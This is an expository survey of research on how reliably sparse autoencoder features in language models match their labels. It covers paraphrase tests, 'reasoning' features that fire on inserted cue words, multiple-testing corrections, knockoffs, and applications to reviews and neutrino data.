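Some misses may result more from the design of the dictionary than from meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied dictionaries for GPT-2 that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. Relatively rare features, active 0.5% to 5% of the time, stayed active on 65% of paraphrases in a small dictionary with $k=32$ and on 58.5% in a larger one with $k=128$. Common features stayed active on at least 95% of paraphrases in both.

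The researchers then varied the size of the dictionary and $k$ separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rare features' sensitivity by about 15 percentage points, while varying the size changed it by only about 2 points. With a higher $k$, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below it. One feature ranked 128th, the lowest rank that still counted as active, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

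These figures come from applying the dictionary to an average over all the tokens in a text, although it was trained mainly on single tokens. The size of the problem also varies by model. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, rare features stayed active on at least 93% of paraphrases. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend in their Gemma dictionaries, where features were slightly more sensitive if the dictionary allowed more of them to be active. A cutoff can cause misses, but how often it does so in other dictionaries is an open question.

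### Parts of speech in an annotated corpus

Generated texts and paraphrases show what a feature misses, but rarely what else it responds to. A corpus in which people have marked every word can show both. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used the GUM treebank, which contains about 250,000 tokens of English from many genres and gives each word one of 17 tags, such as noun, verb or determiner.

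They studied groups of features in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B. For each tag, they trained a simple classifier on the feature activations and ranked the features by how strongly they indicated that tag. They then added features from the top of the list until 95% of the words with the tag activated at least one of them. This took 34 features for nouns and 16 for prepositions and similar words.

On the held-out part of the treebank, most groups were still active on 95% or more of the right words. The noun group was active on 94.9% of nouns and the determiner group on 97.7% of determiners. This shows that the groups were not merely fitted to the words used to choose them, although the held-out words came from the same corpus.

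But several groups were usually active at once. Bondielli and colleagues measured this with a distinctiveness score:

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

$M_{c,c'}$ is the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. The average score was 0.27, where 1 would mean that only the right group is active and 0.06 is chance. The score for nouns was 0.336. Dividing 0.949 by 0.336 gives an average of 2.8 active groups per noun, usually the noun group and about two others.

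The researchers measured precision directly on short sentences they wrote for the test, such as "I walk" and "There is a dog". Recall was 94% but precision was only 19%, so about five groups were active per word, and at most one of them was right.

The short sentences exaggerate the problem because some features respond to the first token of any text, which in "I walk" is half the words. The method also favours recall because it adds features until a group covers enough words, with no limit on false alarms. Even so, knowing only that the noun group caught 95% of nouns gives a very incomplete picture of it.

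High recall doesn't establish that a group represents a grammatical category, either. English has few determiners, so a few features for single words like "the" could cover nearly all of them. To see how much word identity could explain, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag and trained a classifier on those tags. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real tags, so memorising words explains only part of the result.

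### Answerable questions in other datasets

An annotated corpus can still have quirks that make a feature look better than it is. For an abstract concept, a stricter test is whether a feature chosen on one dataset also works on others that express the concept differently. Heindrich and colleagues tested this for answerability in Gemma 2, using five datasets:

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable |
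|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | As in SQuAD, with different passages and questions |
| BoolQ | The passage doesn't settle a yes/no question |
| Equations | The final equation contains a letter with no given value |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of an invented person |

They searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the ones that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples. On new SQuAD questions, the best features at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time. A linear probe, which can use the model's whole activation vector, reached about 90%.

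According to Heindrich and colleagues, transfer to the other datasets ranged from almost random to better than the probe. Several features did well on the equations, and a few matched the probe on IDK. Some also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but performance on BoolQ was poor. Heindrich adds in *Understanding SAE features using sparse feature circuits*, a page about the project's funding and results, that no feature reliably beat the probe on all the other datasets.

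Rewording the instructions made little difference, so the features were not simply tied to one prompt. Combining more features improved accuracy on the dataset used to choose them, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

When the researchers searched the dictionary separately for each dataset, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%. At layer 20, however, the best features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones they had found with SQuAD.

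These features may be tracking something narrower than answerability. A feature for famous names would separate the real actors from the invented people, and a feature for letters that have appeared before could separate the answerable equations from the unanswerable ones. A researcher who looked at only one dataset could label either feature "answerable question". The linear probes also transferred unevenly, and their results depended on which SQuAD examples they were trained on, so the problem is not limited to sparse autoencoders.

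### Whether the feature or its label is at fault

A feature that fails such a test could still be sound but have too broad a label. A model may use different features to represent political leaders in different languages. If a feature covers only some languages, the mistake would be to label it "political leaders" without mentioning that limit.

This is convincing when the limits are easy to describe. "Apostrophes, except in contractions" is a better label than "apostrophes", and "famous names" would be better than "answerable question" if that is what the feature tracks. Huang, Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that some features may correctly fail to activate on a paraphrase, because they represent the wording that the paraphrase changed.

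It is less convincing for the failures Tian and colleagues found. Their judges could not distinguish most of the texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples, so they could hardly have written a narrower label that excluded those texts. If a feature drops out because its rank fell from 128th to 155th, there may be no difference in meaning for a label to describe.

At layer 53, the features missed 34.6% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. Perhaps a third of the features never respond to Serbian Cyrillic, in which case a more careful label would solve the problem. Or perhaps every feature responds about two-thirds of the time, and the label would have to give a rate. There is too little data per feature to tell which is true, since the study has 1,392 pairs for 555 features at that layer, or about 2.5 sentences per feature.

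Someone who uses a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model needs to know where it works. Besides the concept, the label should name the languages and kinds of text the feature was tested on, and give the share of relevant passages it caught in each. Even a note that the feature is untested outside English would make a label more informative than most. The label should also give how often the feature was active on unrelated passages, and specify whether, to count as a detection, the feature had to be active on the relevant word, anywhere in the passage or at the end.

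Karne suggests showing the labelling model examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences. He tested neither idea. Measuring the range of a single feature would take much more text than his study used. To estimate its hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 100 independent passages about the concept in each language and alphabet.

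## "Reasoning" features that fire on a few inserted words

To find "reasoning" features, researchers have compared each feature's activity on text that contains step-by-step reasoning with its activity on text that doesn't. Like the answerability study, this approach starts with a concept and searches a dictionary for features that match it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether features found this way deserve the name. Inserting a few words into ordinary text was often enough to activate them, and none of the features they examined more closely met their criteria for tracking reasoning.

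### Choosing features by contrast

Researchers call this method contrastive selection. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's strongest activation in each text. The reasoning texts were either worked solutions to hard maths problems or answers to general questions with the steps written out. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standardized difference between two averages:

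$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{R}-\bar a_i^{N}}{s_i},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\frac{(s_i^{R})^2+(s_i^{N})^2}{2}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{R}$ and $\bar a_i^{N}$ are feature $i$'s average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s_i^{R}$ and $s_i^{N}$ are the standard deviations. This form of $s_i$ assumes two groups of equal size. If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on non-reasoning text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

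The top 100 features became the candidates. In the main experiments, their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04. Each candidate alone is a weak detector. In one set with an average $d$ of 0.83, a random reasoning text activated a candidate more strongly than a random ordinary text only about two times in three.

The two kinds of text differ in more than reasoning. Written-out reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", and the maths solutions also differ in subject matter. A feature that fires on every "wait" would rank highly even if it also fired on "please wait by the entrance".

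For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features chosen with maths solutions and the top 100 chosen with general answers had only 11 to 32 in common. This suggests a problem, because a feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

### Inserting the words into other text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of the tokens, two of the pairs or one of the triples into ordinary passages, trying eight methods in all, such as putting tokens at the start or swapping them for random words. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and graded each feature by the method that shifted its activation most:

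| Grade | Shift in activation ($d$) | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | p ≥ 0.05 if not significant |

They ran 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The ranges below cover the layers and texts tested for each model.

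| Model | Large shift | Any shift of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% to 54% | 45% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% to 66% | 72% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% to 46% | 59% to 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% to 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% to 8% | 43% to 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% to 2% | 43% to 56% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45–90% of candidates respond to insertion, covers the 14 main configurations in the first three rows. Including the other eight widens the range to 43–96%. The highest figures, 95% and 96%, come from two configurations that repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with other ranking measures.

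The headline figure also counts small shifts. In the Gemma 2 models, hardly any candidates shifted by a large amount, so "token-driven" would describe most of them poorly. Still, the small shifts are probably not due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors, and fewer than 1% of unresponsive features should reach it in eight tries.

The comparison was with unaltered passages, so some of the shift could come from disrupting the text. The experiment lacked a control set of passages with three arbitrary words inserted.

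It also matters whether the inserted words raise the activation all the way to the level of real reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, insertion raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median, which better reflects typical activation, rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning text.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

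A "context-dependent" feature is simply one that the inserted tokens failed to activate. It could still depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing. To check, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it. Gemini guessed what the feature responded to and then wrote two kinds of test:

- **Non-reasoning text that fits the guess.** This counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
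- **A paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature.** This counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

Feature 4010 of a Gemma 3 4B dictionary, for example, was active on step-by-step solutions to simple sums, including one about a girl with 7 marbles who finds 2 more. It was also strongly active on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on to describe crumbs and paper towels. When Gemini reworded the marble solution to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles", the feature no longer responded, even though the solution still added 7 and 2 to get 9. The feature appears to respond to the "I" in "First, I need to". That phrase is longer than anything the insertion test used, which may be why the feature had passed.

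In the main configurations, 364 candidates remained after the insertion test. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them, at most 20 per configuration, and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. They also found none in another 126 checks across the other eight configurations. These samples could have missed some genuine features. For example, one configuration had 55 remaining candidates, and if six were genuine, a sample of 20 would have had about a 6% chance of missing all six.

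The paper prints the counterexamples for 20 features, all chosen using the general answers. Most of them responded to stock phrases such as "To tackle this effectively" and "My approach begins with". The same phrases recur in that dataset's answers about databases, fractions and creative writing, so the selection seems to have picked up the dataset's writing style.

### Why a sparse dictionary might keep the cue

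Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why sparse dictionaries might favour such phrases. It treats the model's activation on a reasoning text as a fixed cue plus content that varies from text to text:

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+\sum_{i=2}^{k}x_i\mathbf{v}_i$$

The $\mathbf{v}_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The cue, such as the word "wait", always appears along $\mathbf{v}_1$ with strength $a$. The $x_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $b^2/(k-1)$, so the varied content has the same average squared length, $b^2$, however many directions it spans.

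Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions, and the feature activations $z_i$ minimize the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. Because the directions are perpendicular, each activation can be worked out separately. The penalty shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a strength of $a-\lambda/2$. The varied coefficients have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so as the number of directions grows, almost all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits how much survives:

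$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k}z_i^2\Big]\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, if $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cutoff is 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the varied content is spread over four directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.5, and around half of the squared length remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, each coefficient is typically about 0.1, and about 1% of the squared length remains. The paper proves a similar result for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

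The theorem simplifies real dictionaries, whose directions are learned, are not perpendicular, and outnumber the dimensions of the space. Real text also does not vary like random noise. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of training.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If a model had a stable direction for revising a plan, the same calculation would apply to that direction, and the dictionary would keep it too. The theorem explains how a dictionary could capture "wait" and lose the reasoning around it, but it cannot establish whether models have a stable direction for reasoning.

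### What happens when researchers amplify these features

Several earlier studies made a stronger case for reasoning features by using them to change the model's behaviour. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) started with a list of ten words that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than reference solutions do. They ranked the features of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by their activity around these words. After reading examples for the top 200, they kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

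Amplifying some of these features improved the model's results. The best one raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. Another lengthened its reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 20.5%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. The researchers also chose nine of the ten features they tested fully because they had done best on MATH-500, which inflates the gains on that benchmark.

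Galichin and colleagues' comparison with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, is harder to explain by cue words alone. None of the 46 features had a close match in a dictionary trained on the base model and ordinary text. After further training on reasoning traces, still using the base model, 4% had one. With both the traces and the reasoning model, 51% to 60% did. A feature for the word "wait" should be learnable from any model run on the traces, so these features may reflect something the reasoning model acquired in training. But a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed features whose directions had rotated.

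Ma and colleagues tested the same dictionary. Up to 77% of their candidates responded to inserted words, and none of the 40 remaining candidates they examined passed. However, they chose their candidates by Cohen's $d$, so it is unclear how many of the 46 features were among them. Galichin and colleagues selected features for being active near cue words, so there is little reason to expect those features to do better in an insertion test.

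If a "reasoning" feature only makes the model write a cue word, raising that word's probability directly should work just as well. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on five strategies, including backtracking and planning. Three language models judged whether the altered text showed the intended strategy more clearly than the original. On AIME problems, amplifying a feature succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 41% for boosting the strategy's keywords. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 87% and 49%. Switching strategies also corrected some faulty solutions and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

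This is good evidence that the features do more than promote a few keywords. It is weaker evidence that they represent strategies, because Fang and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the last layer of each model. If the dictionaries were trained on that layer's output, only the conversion to token probabilities comes afterwards, so amplifying a feature can affect the text only by making some next tokens more likely than others. The feature may simply promote a better list of words than the one the researchers chose.

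*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, an earlier study by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, copied feature activations between runs instead of amplifying them. It ran two Pythia models on maths problems with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Copying a small set of features from the step-by-step run into the plain run significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. The copied activations therefore carried something useful for answering in the larger model, but the features could still fail a paraphrase test.

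Ma and colleagues also amplified three features of Gemma 3 12B. They understate the effects by describing them as minimal or slightly harmful. Amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, and amplifying another reduced it to 20.2%, both below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. On AIME, accuracy was 26.7% before amplification and 20%, 10% and 26.7% with the three features amplified. The intervention added twice each feature's maximum activation and may simply have damaged the output, so these results are little help in deciding what the features represent.

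The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues treats the two lines of work as compatible, because these features can change a model's reasoning traces or strategies while insertion and paraphrase tests can still give reason to doubt the name "reasoning".

### How strict the criteria should be

Ma and colleagues count a feature as genuine only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive when other text contains reasoning phrases, and stays active when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the style. They call this definition intentionally strict.

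One objection is that a cue can be part of the behaviour. After a model writes "wait", the word becomes part of the text it continues from, which may help it go back and check its work. A feature that promotes "wait" could then be part of how the model backtracks. Ma and colleagues agree that wording can be a real part of how reasoning is expressed, but their point is about the feature's name. They seem right about that, because a feature that fires on "wait" in any context is a bad detector of backtracking, even if amplifying it causes some backtracking.

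The counterexamples are a weaker part of the study. One supposedly non-reasoning passage begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and its narrator then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low. Most people would call that reasoning. One of the supposed paraphrases is a single sentence about how context helps AI systems interpret users, with none of the reasoning steps left. If a feature doesn't fire on that sentence, the missing reasoning may be why. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and also made the final classifications, and the paper reports no human check of either.

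The procedure also looks for failures without measuring how common they are. The search stops after three false positives and three false negatives, and a feature that classified 95% of ordinary passages correctly could still produce that many. Ma and colleagues did not run the same procedure on features with uncontroversial names, which would have shown how many good features it rejects.

Even with these reservations, examples like feature 4010 are convincing, since wiping a table is clearly not arithmetic and the reworded sum clearly is.

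### Whether one feature could track reasoning

Reasoning can run over hundreds of tokens and many layers, whereas an SAE feature usually describes one token at one layer. Ma and colleagues accept that the relevant information could be spread over many features, mixed with cues in a single feature, or represented in a way that no single direction captures, and their results do not rule out any of these. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens also made it hard to find a feature for anything that unfolds slowly, such as trying a plan, hitting an obstacle and changing course.

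A single feature might be more likely to deserve its name if the name is narrower and the feature covers a longer stretch of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they picked one feature and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then tested each feature on passages that a language model had rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove the cue words.

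The backtracking feature from one chunk dictionary detected 66% of these passages. The features from two ordinary token-level dictionaries detected under 5%, no more than the false-alarm rate the cutoff allowed.

The researchers deliberately made the test harder for the token-level dictionaries. They found the words that activated those dictionaries' features, removed them from the cue-free passages, and added them to another set of passages that contained no reasoning. They argue that someone searching for reasoning also wants the examples without obvious cues. That is fair, but this design means the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary text.

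The results for all five kinds of reasoning together are more modest. Wang and colleagues score a feature by averaging the share of cue-free reasoning it fires on with the share of cue-only passages it doesn't fire on. Three versions of a chunk dictionary scored between 59% and 64%, while the token-level dictionaries scored 47% and 26%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because its two shares would be 0% and 100%.

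## Searching thousands of features for one that tracks sentiment

The search for reasoning features began by ranking every feature in a dictionary on how well it separated two sets of texts. Some feature will always rank first, even if none is related to the difference between the texts, and the more features are ranked, the better the top one tends to look by chance.

Suppose someone searches a dictionary of 32,768 features for ones that track sentiment, using 200 positive and 200 negative film reviews. For each feature, they compare the average activation in the two groups and compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature is unrelated to sentiment. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally called significant, so even if none of the features is related to sentiment, about 1,638 of them (5%) will pass. If the features are also independent of each other,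 the best will typically have a p-value of about 0.00003 and a Cohen's *d* of about 0.4, close to a medium effect. Brain imaging has the same problem, which once made a scan of a dead salmon seem to show activity.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of about 0.0000015, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

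The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false positives in exchange for finding more real features. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{q\,r}{m},$$

and selects the first $r$ features. With $q$ at 10% and $r$ at 100, the cutoff is about 0.0003. Around ten of 32,768 unrelated features would fall below that by chance, which is 10% of the 100 selected. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the share of false findings averaged over many repetitions of the study. The share in any one list can be higher.

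To compare the rules, suppose that 100 of the features really do track sentiment, each with a true *d* of 0.5:

| Rule | Real features found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 100 | 1,633 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | about 91 | about 10 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | about 55 | almost always none |

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives a similar calculation for economists who use SAE features to analyse survey answers. If an experiment affected 100 of about 10,000 features, 83% of the results with p below 0.05 would be false. Carlson limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries, which is less strict than Bonferroni for $k$ above 1. The method also allows for complicated dependence between features, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only under independence or certain kinds of dependence.

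### Permutation tests and a second sample

A permutation test gets its p-value from the data, with no assumption about the shape of the activations. The researcher shuffles the "positive" and "negative" labels among the reviews, recalculates the feature's difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. (Counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles keeps it above zero.)

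Testing thousands of features separately by shuffling the labels takes many shuffles. A thousand shuffles cannot produce a p-value below about 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features takes more than 655,000. A version that needs fewer shuffles applies each one to every feature and records only the largest difference in the dictionary. After 1,000 such shuffles, a feature passes at the 5% level if its real difference exceeds at least 95% of the recorded maximums. Using the same shuffle for every feature also preserves the correlations between features.

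None of these rules corrects the inflated effect sizes of the features they select. An observed difference is the true difference plus noise, so picking the largest observed differences favors features whose difference was increased by noise. In the example above, the real features that pass Bonferroni have an average observed *d* of about 0.57, although the true value is 0.5. The best of a list of unrelated features has an observed *d* of 0.4, although its true value is zero. The noise in new reviews played no part in the selection, so *d* measured on them averages 0.5 for the real features and zero for the unrelated one.

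Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give a real example that uses properties of test questions instead of features. They looked for properties that predict when Claude Haiku 4.5 answers wrongly. On one benchmark, 20 of 34 candidate properties came with a difference in error rate of at least 10 percentage points. Only one stood out against shuffled versions, with a difference of 36 points and a p-value of 0.008. After a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for all 34 candidates, its p-value was 0.28, and on new questions the difference was 5 points.

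A failed confirmation doesn't prove there is no effect, especially with small samples. Repantis and colleagues simulated a true difference of 15 points, with about as many questions as they had for that benchmark, and their procedure confirmed it less than 4% of the time.

### Knockoffs, and 129 features for film reviews

Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025) applied a more elaborate control to sentiment features in Pythia-70M. It used 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Of the 32,768 features in the dictionary for the model's layer 3, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

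The control uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to problems with more variables than observations, such as finding the genetic variants behind a disease. Knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the originals do, and each knockoff has the same correlation with every other feature as its original does. But the procedure generates them without using the labels, so they add no information about sentiment beyond what the originals contain.

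A feature can look useful merely because it is correlated with one that is. Shuffling its values would break that correlation, so the original would look better than the shuffled version even if it added no information beyond the other feature. A knockoff copy keeps the correlation, so such a feature has no advantage over it.

Enkhbayar trained one classifier on all 512 features and their 512 copies. The classifier gives each a weight, and the statistic for feature $j$ is the difference between the sizes of the two weights:

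$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If a feature adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones lie above $t$. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j: W_j\ge t\}\big)}\le 0.1.$$

This came to 0.158, and 129 features reached it. The formula allows at most 11 features at or below −0.158, since 12/129 is just under 10%.

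### Problems with the sentiment study

The false-discovery guarantee requires copies of the features that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. The feature with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5% of the inputs. A Gaussian copy of it is nonzero on practically every input and often negative, so the two are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar mentions the "Gaussian surrogate" in the abstract, but still lists control of false discoveries without assuming normality as a contribution.

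It is unclear how much this matters. Candès and colleagues offered preliminary evidence that the method still works when the distribution is only estimated, though a bell curve is a poor estimate of the distribution of an activation that is zero 95% of the time. A placebo test, which Carlson recommends for a different procedure, would check this directly, but Enkhbayar does not report one. It would involve shuffling the sentiment labels, rerunning the whole analysis and counting the selected features, all of which must be false positives.

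Choosing the 512 features by their activity is legitimate because it didn't use the labels. But the 512 are only 1.6% of the dictionary, and seven of the ten with the highest statistics were active on more than half of the inputs. A feature for a rarer kind of praise or complaint may have been left out of the analysis.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. Enkhbayar compares it with 50% for guessing, which is too low a baseline for training data. The main text describes a classifier with 1,024 inputs, counting the copies. Ordinary least squares with 1,024 columns of random numbers would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 coin flips in its own training data. According to a figure caption, however, the classifier used only the selected features, and with 129 random columns the accuracy would be about 57%. The classifier's penalty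 on large weights reduces this overfitting somewhat, but measuring the reduction would require testing on new sentences.

Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features had much higher $W$ than the rest, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.79. This difference was inevitable because the features were selected for high $W$. Random values from a normal distribution, split at the top quarter, give a *d* of about 2.7.

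The study's results don't support its boldest conclusion, that the other 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". The highest statistic among the rejected features was 0.157, just short of the threshold. The results also suggest that more than 129 features are informative. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If useless features split evenly between positive and negative, they account for at most about 180 of the positive statistics, which leaves roughly 150 from informative features.

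More importantly, the method measures whether a feature adds information that the others lack. If two features are both active on exactly the positive reviews, neither adds anything to the other, so the method counts both as useless even though each tracks sentiment perfectly. Feature splitting makes this kind of redundancy likely.

Selection also doesn't show what the 129 features mean. Enkhbayar acknowledges this and did not try to name them. A feature could predict sentiment because it responds to exclamation marks, the word "not" or a genre that critics dislike.

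### Testing the names on new text

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) presented HypotheSAEs, a method that also names the selected features and then tests the names. They trained their sparse autoencoders on text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a whole text, so their results are about the texts, not the workings of a language model.

One of their datasets consists of Yelp restaurant reviews rated one to five stars. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on 200,000 reviews and used a regression to select the 20 that best predicted the rating. GPT-4o named each feature from ten reviews that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly. GPT-4o mini then read 10,000 held-out reviews and marked which of the 20 named properties each one had. It saw the names but not the feature activations, so a predictive feature with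 a bad name would fail this test.

The researchers put all 20 properties into one regression and required a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. The correction is mild because the earlier data had already narrowed down the candidates. On each of three datasets, 15 of the 20 passed, for a total of 45 out of 60. None of the three other methods they tried had more than 24 pass. Reviews that mentioned food poisoning, for instance, averaged 2.3 stars lower than the others.

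Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a name can lose. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't. For the name, compare texts with and without the named concept. Then

$$|S_{\text{name}}-S_{\text{feature}}|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{specificity},\ \text{sensitivity})}{\min\big(P(\text{concept absent}),\ P(\text{feature inactive})\big)}.$$

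If both proportions are 90% and the feature and concept each occur in 5% of texts, the two differences can be at most 0.11 apart. If specificity is 50%, which was the average in the audit of GPT-4's best neuron labels, that limit rises above 0.5 and guarantees very little.

The choice of name mattered for predicting ratings. For each of 20 Yelp features, the researchers generated ten names and kept the best and the worst, judged by how well each separated strong from weak activations. The 20 best names together explained 76% of the variance in held-out ratings, while the 20 worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best name, about billing and refund disputes, explained 10% of the variance by itself, while the worst, about managers responding to complaints, explained 0.3%.

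But passing this test mainly confirms a claim about restaurants, because "Describes a specific instance of poor customer service" would predict a low rating whichever feature had suggested it. The separate score for how well a name fits its feature cannot measure sensitivity, because it compares strong activations with weak ones.

A feature's name can also be accurate and still lead readers to the wrong explanation. In speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the best predictors that the speaker was a Republican. Republicans probably used this procedural phrase more because they held the majority and ran the proceedings. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method to account for other variables when selecting features, which could help in such cases.

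### Neutrino features and competing explanations

Physics data make it easier to rule out such explanations because the competing variables are measured. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. They used the first to train a dictionary of 1,024 features, the second to check its reconstructions, the third to find candidate features, the fourth to test those candidates, and the fifth for interventions.

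One concept was a "clean" event, with almost no auxiliary pulses (signals that the detector did not fully digitise and that are more likely to be noise). Another was an event dominated by such pulses. A feature's score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random event of the target kind activates it more strongly than a random event of the contrasting kind, with ties counting as half. The researchers then recalculated the score on events matched for brightness, number of pulses and direction, to see whether one of these explained the result. These are six of the 13 leading candidates from the discovery set:

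| Feature | Target | Target's frequency in the top 1% of activations, relative to all events | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 15.4 times | 0.91 | 0.82 | Kept |
| 1006 | Clean | 14.9 times | 0.70 | 0.70 | Kept as secondary |
| 946 | Clean | 15.2 times | 0.60 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| 751 | Clean | 6.1 times | 0.63 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| 195 | Auxiliary | 7.1 times | 0.83 | 0.83 | Kept |
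| 261 | Auxiliary | 19.0 times | 0.66 | 0.64 | Rejected |

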